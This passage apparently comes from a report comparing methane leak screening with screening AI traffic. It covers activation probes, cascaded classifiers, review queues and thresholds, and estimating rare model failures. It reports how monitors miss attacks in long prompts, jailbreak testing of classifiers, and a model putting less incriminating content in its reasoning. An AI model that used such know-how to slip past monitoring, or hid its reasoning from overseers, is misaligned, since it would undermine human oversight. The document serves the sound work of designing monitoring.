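Fox et al. simulated six years of these programmes at 500 randomly chosen facilities in Alberta and left out the first year's results. New leaks appeared at random, averaging about 2.4 per site a year. Their sizes came from one of two sets of field measurements. One set, from 63 companies, had an extremely heavy tail, with 2% of leaks emitting about 54% of the gas. The other, from the Alberta survey by Ravikumar and colleagues, was closer to the usual pattern, in which 5% of leaks emit half the gas.

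The simulation also varied how accurately the screening measured each site's emissions. Fox et al. compared perfect measurement with two levels of error based on blind tests of real instruments. They based the moderate level on the finding that about 35% of estimates fell within a factor of two of the true rate, and the large level on the finding that about 82% fell within a factor of ten. They ran every case with and without routine venting.

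For each combination, the aim was to find programmes that would cut leaks as much as camera surveys of every site once or three times a year. Screening has to happen more often than the surveys it replaces. If an operator screens three times a year, it can match three surveys a year only by sending a crew to every site each time, which makes the screening pointless.

### What a screening can cost

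The most favourable case combined the heavier-tailed leaks with perfect measurement and no venting. In that case, matching three camera surveys a year took nine screenings, each with follow-up at the top 12% of sites. Crews made about 1.1 inspections per site a year instead of three, so screening saved money only if the nine screenings cost less than 1.9 inspections.

Fox et al. illustrate the accounting with a simpler programme. An operator with 500 sites replaces one camera inspection per site with two screenings, and inspects the top 10% of sites after each.

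| | Inspect every site once | Screen twice, inspect the top 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Camera inspections | 500 | 100 |
| Cost of those inspections | $125,000–225,000 | $25,000–45,000 |
| Screenings | None | 1,000 |
| Money left per screening, for the same total cost | – | $100–180 |
| Money left per screening, for a 30% saving | – | $62.50–112.50 |

The example covers only the cost. Whether this programme would cut leaks as much as annual surveys is a separate question.

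The same accounting works for any tiered programme. Let C be the price of a camera inspection, V the number of inspections per site a year in the ordinary programme, S the number of screenings a year, τ the share of sites that a crew visits after each screening, and d the saving that the operator wants. Then

highest affordable price per screening = C × [(1 − d) × V/S − τ]

With nine screenings and follow-up at 12% of sites, the operator could pay $53 to $96 per screening and break even, or $28 to $51 and save 30%. It could pay more per screening in programmes with fewer screenings and more follow-up. But even in the favourable case, the break-even price rarely exceeded $100 a site, and saving 30% required a price below about $50 to $90.

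In the least favourable case, which combined the milder leak sizes with large measurement errors and venting, every tiered programme cost more than inspecting every site, even if screening was free. Fox et al. consider this case the more realistic of the two.

Whether screening is cheap enough in practice depends on the vehicle. In *Evaluating the benefits of alternative leak detection programs*, Lavoie, Risk and colleagues collected Canadian prices for simulations run by Arolytics, a company that models leak programmes for operators. A camera survey of a typical small processing site cost C$600 to C$1,800, and an aircraft screening cost C$130 to C$255. The aircraft therefore cost about 14% to 22% as much as the survey, while the nine-screening programme breaks even at 21%. Drone and truck screenings cost more per site than the camera survey.

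### How a wrong ranking uses up the saving

In the formula, no money is left for screening once τ, the share of sites that crews visit after each screening, reaches V/S. That limit is one half if two screenings replace one inspection, and one third if nine screenings replace three inspections.

Mistakes in the ranking raise τ towards that limit. A crew sent to the wrong site finds little to repair while a large leak continues elsewhere, so the operator must inspect more sites to get the same reduction. In some scenarios, venting alone more than doubled the number of follow-up inspections. If τ doubled from 12% to 24% in the nine-screening programme, the affordable price per screening would fall to between $23 and $42. If τ tripled, the follow-up inspections alone would cost more than the ordinary programme.

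If the screenings ranked sites no better than chance, crews would need more inspections than with regular surveys to find leaks as quickly. Suppose crews inspected randomly chosen sites after each of the nine screenings a year and found every leak at those sites. By the formula for average time to fix in the previous section, they would have to inspect half of the sites each time to match three regular surveys a year. Each site would get an average of 4.5 inspections a year instead of three, because crews would return to some sites within weeks and leave others alone for a year.

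Routine venting distorts the ranking because an instrument that measures a whole site records only the total of vented and leaked gas. Suppose one site vents 5 kg an hour by design and has no leaks, while another vents nothing and leaks 3 kg an hour. Screening ranks the venting site first, although a crew can repair nothing there. If the equipment vents steadily, the site will rank first again next time. More frequent screening doesn't solve this. In the simulation, venting did about as much damage at every screening frequency, while measurement error did more damage when screenings were rare. Fox et al. made the error proportional to a site's emissions, and leaks have more time to build up between rare screenings.

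An operator could predict each site's venting from its equipment list and logs, then subtract it before ranking the sites. Fox et al. also suggest that regulators could change the target from leaks to all methane, in which case a site with high venting would belong at the top of the list. An AI provider can't change its target so easily, because unusual but legitimate sessions do no harm, even if a screen ranks them highest.

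### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

After each screening, an operator can either inspect every site that seems to emit more than a fixed threshold or inspect a fixed share of sites, such as the 10% that seem to emit the most.

With a fixed threshold, the operator can send a crew as soon as screening finds a high emitter, but the number of inspections is hard to predict. Fox et al. derived their thresholds from the sizes of single leaks. In one of the leak sets, 2% of leaks exceeded about 1.2 kg an hour, but far more than 2% of sites would exceed that rate, because a site can have several leaks and may also vent methane.

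Measurement error adds to the workload. Most sites are below the threshold, so errors push more low emitters above it than high emitters below it.

Inspecting a fixed share of sites keeps the workload, and so the cost, roughly constant. However, the operator has to screen every site before it knows which ones to inspect. It will also send out crews when every site is nearly clean, and too few crews when many sites have large leaks. Errors in the ranking lead to missed leaks rather than extra inspections, so they are easier to overlook.

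Companies in Alberta have used fixed shares. Arolytics' *West Lake Energy Alt-FEMP Pilot Program 2024 Final Performance Report* describes two screenings a year, with crews inspecting 20% of the screened sites after each. Arolytics' *Mancal Energy Inc. Alt-FEMP Pilot Program 2024 Performance Report* describes three aerial screenings in 2024. Crews inspected the top 40% of locations after one screening and the top 20% after each of the other two. Mancal ranked locations by total emission rate, so the venting problem could have affected its ranking.

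### Alberta's equivalence modelling

Alberta lets operators replace the standard camera surveys with another programme that cuts leaks at least as much. The regulator commissioned simulations from a consultancy to decide which programmes qualify. *Alternative Methane Detection Technologies Evaluation Modelling Update* (Moorhouse and Palma, 2025) uses the same simulator as Fox et al. and estimates the follow-up that each kind of mobile screening would need.

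| Detection threshold (kg an hour) | Screenings a year | Flagged sites that crews visit | Inspections per 100 sites a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | All | 88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Top 30% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Those with a source above 7.5 kg an hour | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | All | 82 |
| 1 | 2 | Top 35% | 34 |
| 5 | 2 | All | 45 |
| 5 | 2 | Top 70% | 35 |
| 10 | 3 | All | 31 |

If an instrument can't measure how much a site emits, the operator can't rank the flagged sites, so crews have to visit them all. This is expensive with a sensitive instrument, which flags many small leaks. With a detection threshold of 0.5 kg an hour, ranking reduces inspections from 88 to 32 per 100 sites. With a threshold of 5 kg an hour, it reduces them only from 45 to 35, because the instrument doesn't detect most small leaks.

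The 7.5 kg rule requires more inspections than the top-30% rule, and crews have to reach those sites within 24 hours. Under the 2024 rules, crews had 21 days to inspect a fixed share of sites. Those rules also let operators rank sites by how much their emissions had changed since earlier screenings. This helps with steady venting, because a site that always vents the same amount shows no change and so ranks low.

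These results are much more favourable to tiered programmes than those of Fox et al. Under the standard programme, 34% of the simulated sites would need three camera surveys a year and the rest one, or about 168 inspections per 100 sites. If ranking reduces that to 32, the tiered programme saves money as long as each of its two screenings costs less than 68% as much as a camera inspection. In the nine-screening programme, the limit was 21%. The limits differ partly because most of Alberta's sites need only one survey a year, so two screenings already check them more often than the standard programme does.

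The results also depend on the assumptions. After companies and others questioned the inputs to a 2023 version, the consultancy Highwood Emissions Management and the regulator revised the simulated sites and how the leaks behaved. Most mobile programmes then needed one fewer screening a year.

The test of whether an instrument can measure emissions may be too lenient as well. In the 2024 version, the instrument's average error had to be between −40% and +100%. An instrument that doubled every reading would pass and still rank the sites correctly. One whose readings were far too high at some sites and far too low at others might also pass, but it would rank the sites poorly. The Alberta Energy Regulator (2023) does tell operators to test a screening technology properly before they build a programme around it.

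### Whether camera surveys are a fair standard

Both simulations compare tiered programmes with camera surveys, which may work less well in practice than in the models. In *The Efficacy of Methane Leak Detection and Repair (LDAR) Programs in Practice*, Wilde, Tyner and Johnson (2025) analysed three years of compulsory surveys in British Columbia. At facilities that did all three surveys a year, detected emissions fell by 51%, compared with the 68% predicted by an influential earlier simulation. Accounting for surveys that companies had skipped lowered the reduction to about 40%.

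Even these figures cover only what the crews found. At 326 sites, an aircraft detected 12 times as much methane as the camera surveys. Excluding venting and engine exhaust, which the surveys don't target, the aircraft still detected four times as much. The crews found 2.7 times as many sources as the aircraft, but theirs averaged 0.34 kg of methane an hour, compared with 11 kg for those the aircraft detected. Crews may have underestimated some large leaks, but Wilde and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that the two methods find different sources. Nearly half of the leaks in the camera surveys were inside buildings, where an aircraft would struggle to detect them. Large leaks often came from hatches on top of tanks, which are hard to see from the ground.

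A tiered programme that only matches camera surveys in simulation may therefore outperform them in practice. A regulator that overrates the surveys could reject the programme.

Ground crews in British Columbia traced 192 of the 195 sources that the aircraft had detected. Crews in a tiered programme use the same cameras as the crews that miss large sources, so knowing where to look probably made much of the difference.

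### Auditing wells at random or by remote sensing

Fox et al. assume that the operator has the resources to inspect every site. A regulator usually doesn't, which makes the case for targeting inspections much stronger.

Dunkle Werner and Qiu (2025), in *Information Matters*, estimated what a regulator could achieve by auditing 1% of oil and gas wells and charging fees for leaks. They compared each policy with an unattainable ideal in which operators prevent leaks whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost. Auditing wells uniformly at random achieved 0.3% of the ideal's gains, while using remote sensing to choose the wells achieved 16%, about 50 times as much.

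An earlier version, a chapter of Dunkle Werner's *Essays on Energy and Environmental Economics* (2021), explains the mechanism. In this model, the regulator doesn't repair leaks, so audits work only by deterrence. Operators decide how much effort to put into preventing leaks based on the fee they expect to pay. The data came from aircraft surveys of about 14,400 groups of wells in three US states, of which 2.7% had a detectable leak. If the regulator audits 1% of the groups at random, an operator with a leak has a 1% chance of paying the fee. If the regulator knows which groups are leaking, the same number of audits covers more than a third of them.

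Information about the wells was much less useful for targeting audits than remote sensing. In one set of results from the chapter, uniform audits achieved 3.4% of the ideal's gains. Choosing wells by characteristics such as location and production raised this to 5.4%. Remote sensing raised it to 62%, even though it could detect only the largest leaks. But with the lowest fee and the shortest billing period, even audits based on remote sensing achieved about 1%.

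The published estimate of 16% is well below the 30% to 60% in the chapter's summary, so the order of the policies is more reliable than the size of the gains. The chapter also assumed that remote sensing accurately measured every leak above its detection threshold, which leaves out the ranking errors that made tiered programmes expensive in Fox et al.

The 50-fold difference measures deterrence, so it doesn't apply to a search for faults, but the rate at which audits find leaks does. In these data, a random audit would find a leak 2.7% of the time, while an audit of a well already known to be leaking would find one almost every time, about 37 times as often. AI providers can closely review only a tiny share of sessions, so they are more like this regulator than like an operator choosing between screening its sites and inspecting them all.

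### When screening first pays

For an operator that could inspect everything, the condition is simple. If s is the price of a screening as a share of the price of a close inspection, a tiered programme costs less when

S × (s + τ) < V

A heavy tail lowers τ, because crews can prevent most of the emissions by visiting a few sites. In simulations by Fox et al., milder leak-size distributions required more follow-up than heavier-tailed ones. *Tiered Leak Detection and Repair Programs at Oil and Gas Production Facilities* reports simulations of the Permian Basin, a US region with many very large emitters. Programmes that combined more frequent searches for large emitters with less frequent camera use reduced emissions more than quarterly camera surveys did, and in some cases more than monthly ones.

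The results also depend on a company's mix of sites. Lavoie and colleagues simulated 418 programmes and found that tiered ones could more than halve the cost. On average, tiered programmes also cut emissions by about 20% more than the standard programme. But they cut emissions no more than the standard programme did at the two companies with more than 400 sites each in one region. The standard programme tended to be better value for companies with a larger share of sites that needed three surveys a year.

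A cheap screen is no help if it catches almost nothing. The rules for some wells in British Columbia allow workers to check for leaks by looking, listening and smelling. These checks found nothing at 97% of sites, while full surveys of other wells found emissions at 38%. In the running example, a screen costs one 20,000th as much as a review, so its accuracy is likely to matter more than its price.

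The crew can also find a leak only if it is still active when they arrive. Aircraft can screen sites much faster than camera crews can follow up, and Lavoie and colleagues warn that repairs will be late unless enough crews are available. The delay matters even more for intermittent leaks. Suppose a valve leaks a tenth of the time. A single camera inspection has at most a 10% chance of catching it. In a tiered programme, the valve has to be leaking both when the aircraft passes and when the crew arrives, so the chance is at most 1% if those times are unrelated. Fox et al. assumed that leaks were constant, so even their least favourable case may be too optimistic in this respect. An AI provider can avoid the problem by storing transcripts, because the reviewer can then read exactly what the screen flagged.

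## Screening all AI traffic and reviewing what is flagged

For an AI provider, the main difficulty with screening is that failures are so rare that nearly every session the screen flags is harmless.

### How many flags are real

After screening all 10 million of a day's sessions, the imaginary provider can review 500 of them. Suppose the screen catches 90% of serious and severe failures and doesn't flag minor ones. Ten serious failures happen each day, so the screen flags nine. It also flags 1 in 25,000 harmless sessions, which adds 400 a day. Reviewers can read all 409 flagged sessions, although only about 2% contain a real failure, and they have 91 reviews left for random sampling.

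With a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000, the screen flags 10,000 harmless sessions a day, but reviewers can read only 500 flagged sessions a day. If they choose those at random, they find 0.45 serious failures a day on average. The average wait to find a severe failure rises from 111 days to about six years.

If p is the share of sessions with a failure, r is the catch rate and f is the false-flag rate, then

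share of flags that are real = pr / [pr + (1−p)f]

Only about one session in a million is harmful, so the share of flags that are real depends mostly on how often the screen wrongly flags harmless sessions. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only one real flag a day. For half of the flags to be real at a 90% catch rate, the screen could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless sessions.

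The monitors on Anthropic's internal agents flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the pessimistic case is closer to practice. If the screen also flagged 5% of the provider's 10,000 daily minor failures, it would add 500 flags to the daily queue, enough to use up all the available reviews.

### A cheap signal on every session

The simplest screens are fixed rules, such as Anthropic's search for transcripts that contained public web addresses. A rule takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can check why it flagged a session, but it flags only what its author thought to look for.

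A small classifier trained on labelled examples costs far less to run than a large language model. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which classified refusals by language models, put the cost of 1,000 classifications at about $0.005 with a small classifier and $10 with GPT-4o. At those rates, screening 10 million sessions would cost about $50 with the classifier and $100,000 with GPT-4o. Prices have changed since 2024, and long agent runs cost more to process than single refusals.

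Activation probes can add even less to the cost. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range 0 to 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so only this last step adds computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe using every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion.

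In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to substantial harm, such as those about medical or investment decisions. The probes used about a millionth of the compute that language models needed for the same job. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. On the imaginary provider's traffic, that rate would produce 100,000 false flags a day, so people could not review either method's flags directly.

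Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Training the probe on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used made it more accurate.

Long sessions also cause errors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attack requests in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. A probe that used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3%. But relying on the highest scores can cause false flags, and one such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

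A provider has to decide in advance what each probe should detect, so probes can miss kinds of failure nobody expected. The provider also has to train new probes for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

### A stronger model on what the screen flags

If a flag leads to a second automatic check instead of a refusal or a human review, a false positive uses only a little computing time. The provider can then set the first check's threshold low and have a stronger model clear most of the flags.

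Anthropic built such a system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both the request and the answer. The final decision gives the two scores about equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs.

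| Design | Compute (first design = 100) | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic tested the final design on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, so the classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. At the same rates, the imaginary provider would send 550,000 sessions a day to the classifier and flag 5,000 of them. People could review only a tenth of those, but Anthropic's system automatically refuses what it flags, so nobody has to read each one.

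Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that screening adds roughly 1% to compute for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, measured from the first published version's rate of 0.38%. Its table shows that refusals had already fallen to 0.036% before Anthropic introduced the probe, which cut the added compute to about an eighth of its previous level but raised refusals slightly.

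Paid testers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the final system. At the rate for the first design in the table, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence that the final system costs less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects better.

Google's probes also worked best in combination with a language model. The table shows how often each method made mistakes on its own.

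| Method | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Short attack requests missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% |

The combined system classifies cases by the probe's score when that score is very high or very low, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so here too the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

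McKenzie and colleagues found that scoring every case with a probe, and sending a language model only the 40% of cases nearest the probe's median score, could match using the language model on every case. This suited their test sets because half of the conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic the median session is harmless, so a provider looking for rare failures should send the language model the highest-scoring sessions.

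OpenAI's two-step check for biological misuse, described earlier, also covers cybersecurity in GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on deliberately difficult test cases, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. OpenAI gave no false-flag rates with these figures, so outsiders can't work out what share of flags would be correct.

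Investigating an agent takes more compute than judging a single exchange, as Anthropic's classifier does, because the investigator may have to reconstruct a long series of actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring for training runs and evaluations in which models use tools. Activation classifiers check every token, then increasingly powerful automated investigators examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

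The imaginary provider's $0.001 per session could pay for such a combination. If a nearly free probe sent 5.5% of sessions to a stronger model, the provider could spend about 1.8 cents on each of those. To bring the overall false-flag rate down to 1 in 25,000, the stronger model would have to clear all but one in 1,375 of the harmless sessions it received. It would also have to flag nearly all the real failures it received. If the probe caught 95% of failures and the stronger model caught 95% of those, the two together would catch about 90%.

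The stronger model can't catch a failure that the probe doesn't send it. It may also depend on the agent's written reasoning, which can become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A model that reads one session at a time may also miss a pattern spread over many. OpenAI therefore tracks accounts as well, and sends those that pass certain risk thresholds for deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

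### Ranking flags by expected harm

If the queue is still too long, the provider can rank flags by the probability that each one is real multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose that, in the pessimistic case of 10,000 false flags a day, five of the ten daily serious failures come from privileged agents, three from coding sessions and two from chats. Severe failures are divided as before, with 90% from privileged agents. If the catch rate and false-flag rate are the same in each group, the queue contains the following.

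| Source of flags | Flags a day | Real failures a day | Expected harm a day | Expected harm per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged agents | 105 | 4.5 | $855,000 | $8,200 |
| Coding | 903 | 2.7 | $108,000 | $120 |
| Chats | 9,002 | 1.8 | $27,000 | $3 |

Reviewing 500 flags at random covers 5% of the expected harm in the queue. Reviewing every flag from privileged agents, then using the remaining 395 reviews on coding flags, covers 91% and finds 5.7 serious failures a day instead of 0.45. This ranking uses only the type of session, which the provider knows before anyone reads the session.

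The order doesn't depend on an exact estimate of severe harm. If a severe failure cost $10 million instead of $100 million, a flag from a privileged agent would still carry about 30 times as much expected harm as a coding flag. But the benefit would shrink if privileged agents triggered more false flags, as they might if many of them do security work. At ten times the false-flag rate, they would produce about 1,000 flags a day, and 500 reviews would cover 43% of the expected harm.

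Ranking flagged sessions by probability of failure alone could work badly. If the screen also flagged 1,000 sessions that almost certainly contained minor failures, those would top the list, and reviewers would spend the whole budget on about $5,000 of harm.

A provider could estimate severity with a probe like the one that detects high-stakes conversations, and probability with a separate classifier. The provider could also consider the agent's permissions, since an agent that can't send payments is unlikely to empty a bank account. Harm that has already happened should count only if a review could help reverse it or keep it from happening again.

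### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a screen's threshold catches more failures but also produces more false flags. To decide how far to lower it, the provider should compare the extra harm it could prevent with the cost of the extra reviews. The harm in the table is from serious and severe failures, which together cost an expected $1.1 million a day.

| Catch rate | False-flag rate | Flags a day | Expected harm flagged | Extra harm flagged per extra dollar of review |
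|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 106 | $660,000 | – |
| 90% | 1 in 25,000 | 409 | $990,000 | $54 |
| 95% | 1 in 5,000 | 2,010 | $1,045,000 | $1.72 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,010 | $1,089,000 | $0.27 |

If reviewing a real failure prevented all of its harm, the provider should move from a 90% catch rate to 95%, because each extra dollar would prevent $1.72 of harm. If reviews prevented only half of the harm, each extra dollar would prevent $0.86, and the provider should stay at 90%. In either case, with money for only 500 reviews, it couldn't review every flag at the 95% setting.

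At the 95% setting, the provider flags $26 of harm for each dollar of review, but it already flags nearly all of that harm at the 90% setting. The average return would therefore be misleading, because it makes the threshold look far too strict.

The same reasoning applies to individual flags. A review is worth its cost if

probability that the flag is real × harm × share of harm a review can prevent > cost of the review

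If the provider can't afford every review that passes this test, it should start with those that prevent the most harm per dollar. In the ranking example, coding flags pass because a $20 review prevents up to $120 of harm. Chat flags fail, so their expected harm wouldn't justify reviewing them even with a larger budget.

The best threshold also depends on the cost of reviewing each flag. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by giving the false-flag rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. For the imaginary provider, raising the false-flag rate by one percentage point adds 100,000 flags a day. Having people review them all would cost $2 million, while lowering the catch rate by one point would let through an expected $11,000 of harm. The false-flag rate should therefore get about 180 times the weight of the miss rate. But if a model reviewed the extra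 flags for 2 cents each, they would cost only $2,000, and the miss rate should get more than five times the weight of the false-flag rate.

### Legitimate work that resembles misuse

False flags are more common in some lines of work than in others. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security prompts, such as requests to explain a past breach or check code for weaknesses. If its errors were independent, someone who sent ten such security prompts would have a 78% chance of being flagged at least once. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

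A transcript may not show whether someone has permission to test a system, because permission often depends on a contract or on who owns the target. A provider can check this separately. OpenAI has programmes that give verified security workers and biology organisations wider access, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

Authorised testing can take up most of a review queue, as it did when Anthropic rechecked its contractors' traffic. Excluding known testers would have saved a lot of reading, but excluding every authorised exercise would have hidden the Claude break-ins, which also happened during planned security exercises. A safer rule is to clear a flag only if the agent's actions stay within the permitted targets and methods.

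False flags can also interrupt people's work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that monitoring may slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including defensive security work and long agent runs. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the system may ask users to review a paused action before the agent continues. Users know what they asked for, so they can help decide whether an agent has exceeded its instructions. User review offers no protection when the user is misusing the model.

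### What people add and how many flags they can read

Human reviewers are the most expensive part of the system, but they can find out things that aren't in the transcript by calling a customer, checking a contract or looking at what happened on the affected computer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flag doesn't establish that an agent disobeyed its instructions, and recommends comparing the agent's actions with the intended work.

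Reviewers also make mistakes. Almost every flag is false, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. If each reviewer reads 20 flags a day, the provider needs about 20 reviewers in the optimistic case, and each sees a real failure every two or three working days but a severe one only about once in ten years. If tired reviewers recognise 70% of the failures they read instead of 95%, the share of failures the whole system catches falls from 86% to 63%.

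A second automatic check could shorten the queue, but it would also dismiss some real failures. If it removed 80% of the false flags and 5% of the real ones, about one flag in ten would be real, instead of one in 45. The provider would save $6,400 a day on reviews, but reviewers would no longer see failures that account for about $50,000 of expected harm. If they recognised 70% of the real failures in the full queue, they would have to recognise about 74% in the shorter one to catch as much harm.

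Grouping related flags is less risky. If one broken tool causes 100 flags, a reviewer can examine a few in detail and check whether the others match. The provider should still rank the group by its total expected harm.

A monitoring system also needs a rule for cases that reviewers can't resolve. For its internal training and evaluation runs, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. Pausing an internal run mostly delays the company's own work. If the same rule applied to customers, more false flags would cause them to lose work.

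### The privacy cost of screening everything

When a provider screens all traffic, software processes every conversation, including those about illness, work or family problems. People don't necessarily read more of them. The imaginary provider pays for 500 reviews a day with screening and 1,000 with uniform sampling. But screening concentrates those reviews on people whose legitimate work or circumstances resemble misuse, so reviewers may repeatedly read conversations from the same security researcher or doctor.

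The provider can limit access by keeping only a score for most sessions and storing the text of flagged ones for a short time. At a false-flag rate of 1 in 25,000, it would store about 146,000 harmless sessions a year for review, compared with 3.65 million at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But deleting unflagged text would prevent later searches like Anthropic's search for more break-ins.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for sensitive traits, such as a user's vulnerabilities, could make manipulation or surveillance easier. A provider could reduce this risk by screening for dangerous actions instead of personal traits where possible.

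Privacy rules can limit both review and measurement. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data, and its safety alerts to those customers may not give a reason. It advises developers to keep the records they need to investigate. To estimate how often GPT-5.6 would break content rules, OpenAI sampled only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. The estimates may not apply to users who don't allow this if they use ChatGPT differently.

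## Estimating failures too rare to appear in any sample

Screening and review can find a severe failure only after it has begun, and each one costs the imaginary provider $100 million. To estimate the risk earlier, the provider can test the model by collecting thousands of answers to the same query and measuring how close that query comes to causing a failure.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

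A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* calls the chance of a bad answer the query's elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large set of queries comes from the few with the highest probabilities. The researchers use those few to forecast how high the probabilities will go in a much larger set:

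1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n reaches. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives

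−ln(highest probability among n queries) = C / n^k

where C and k come from the fitted line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Ten times as many queries halve the exponent, so the worst of 10,000 queries should fail about 1% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 10% of the time. A test that asked each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found nothing.

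The main experiments covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Another Claude model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts for sets up to about a thousand times as large. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries. The paper gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

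| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability in the larger set | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The log-normal curve underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the extremes. Brandt and colleagues found the same weakness in log-normal curves fitted to methane leaks.

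Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. Real failures can take many forms, so the researchers also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated a failure. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

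The imaginary provider would have to extrapolate further than this. One day's traffic is 10,000 times larger than a test set of 1,000 queries, and the provider's severe failures occur once in a billion sessions. The forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and increasingly so over larger extrapolations.

### Measuring one query's failure probability

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating it by direct sampling is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests and shows how much a few samples can miss. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

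Their remedy is importance sampling, applied to a model's answers instead of to live sessions. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which pushes it towards compliance. They then sample k answers from the copy and weight each one:

estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of [chance that the original writes it / chance that the copy writes it]

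Suppose half of the copy's 1,000 answers are harmful, and the copy is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful answer. The original's estimated failure rate is then 0.5/10,000, or 1 in 20,000. At that rate, a direct sample of 1,000 answers from the original would contain no failure 95% of the time.

The estimate is unbiased as long as the copy could write anything the original could. But if the copy rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one far too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the original's word choices into the copy's, or by letting the original finish an answer that the copy began. They report that their method matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison can test the method only on failures common enough to appear in 10,000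 samples.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once from the original model, rather than from an unsafe copy of it, and pause at intervals to move effort towards the answers that look dangerous.

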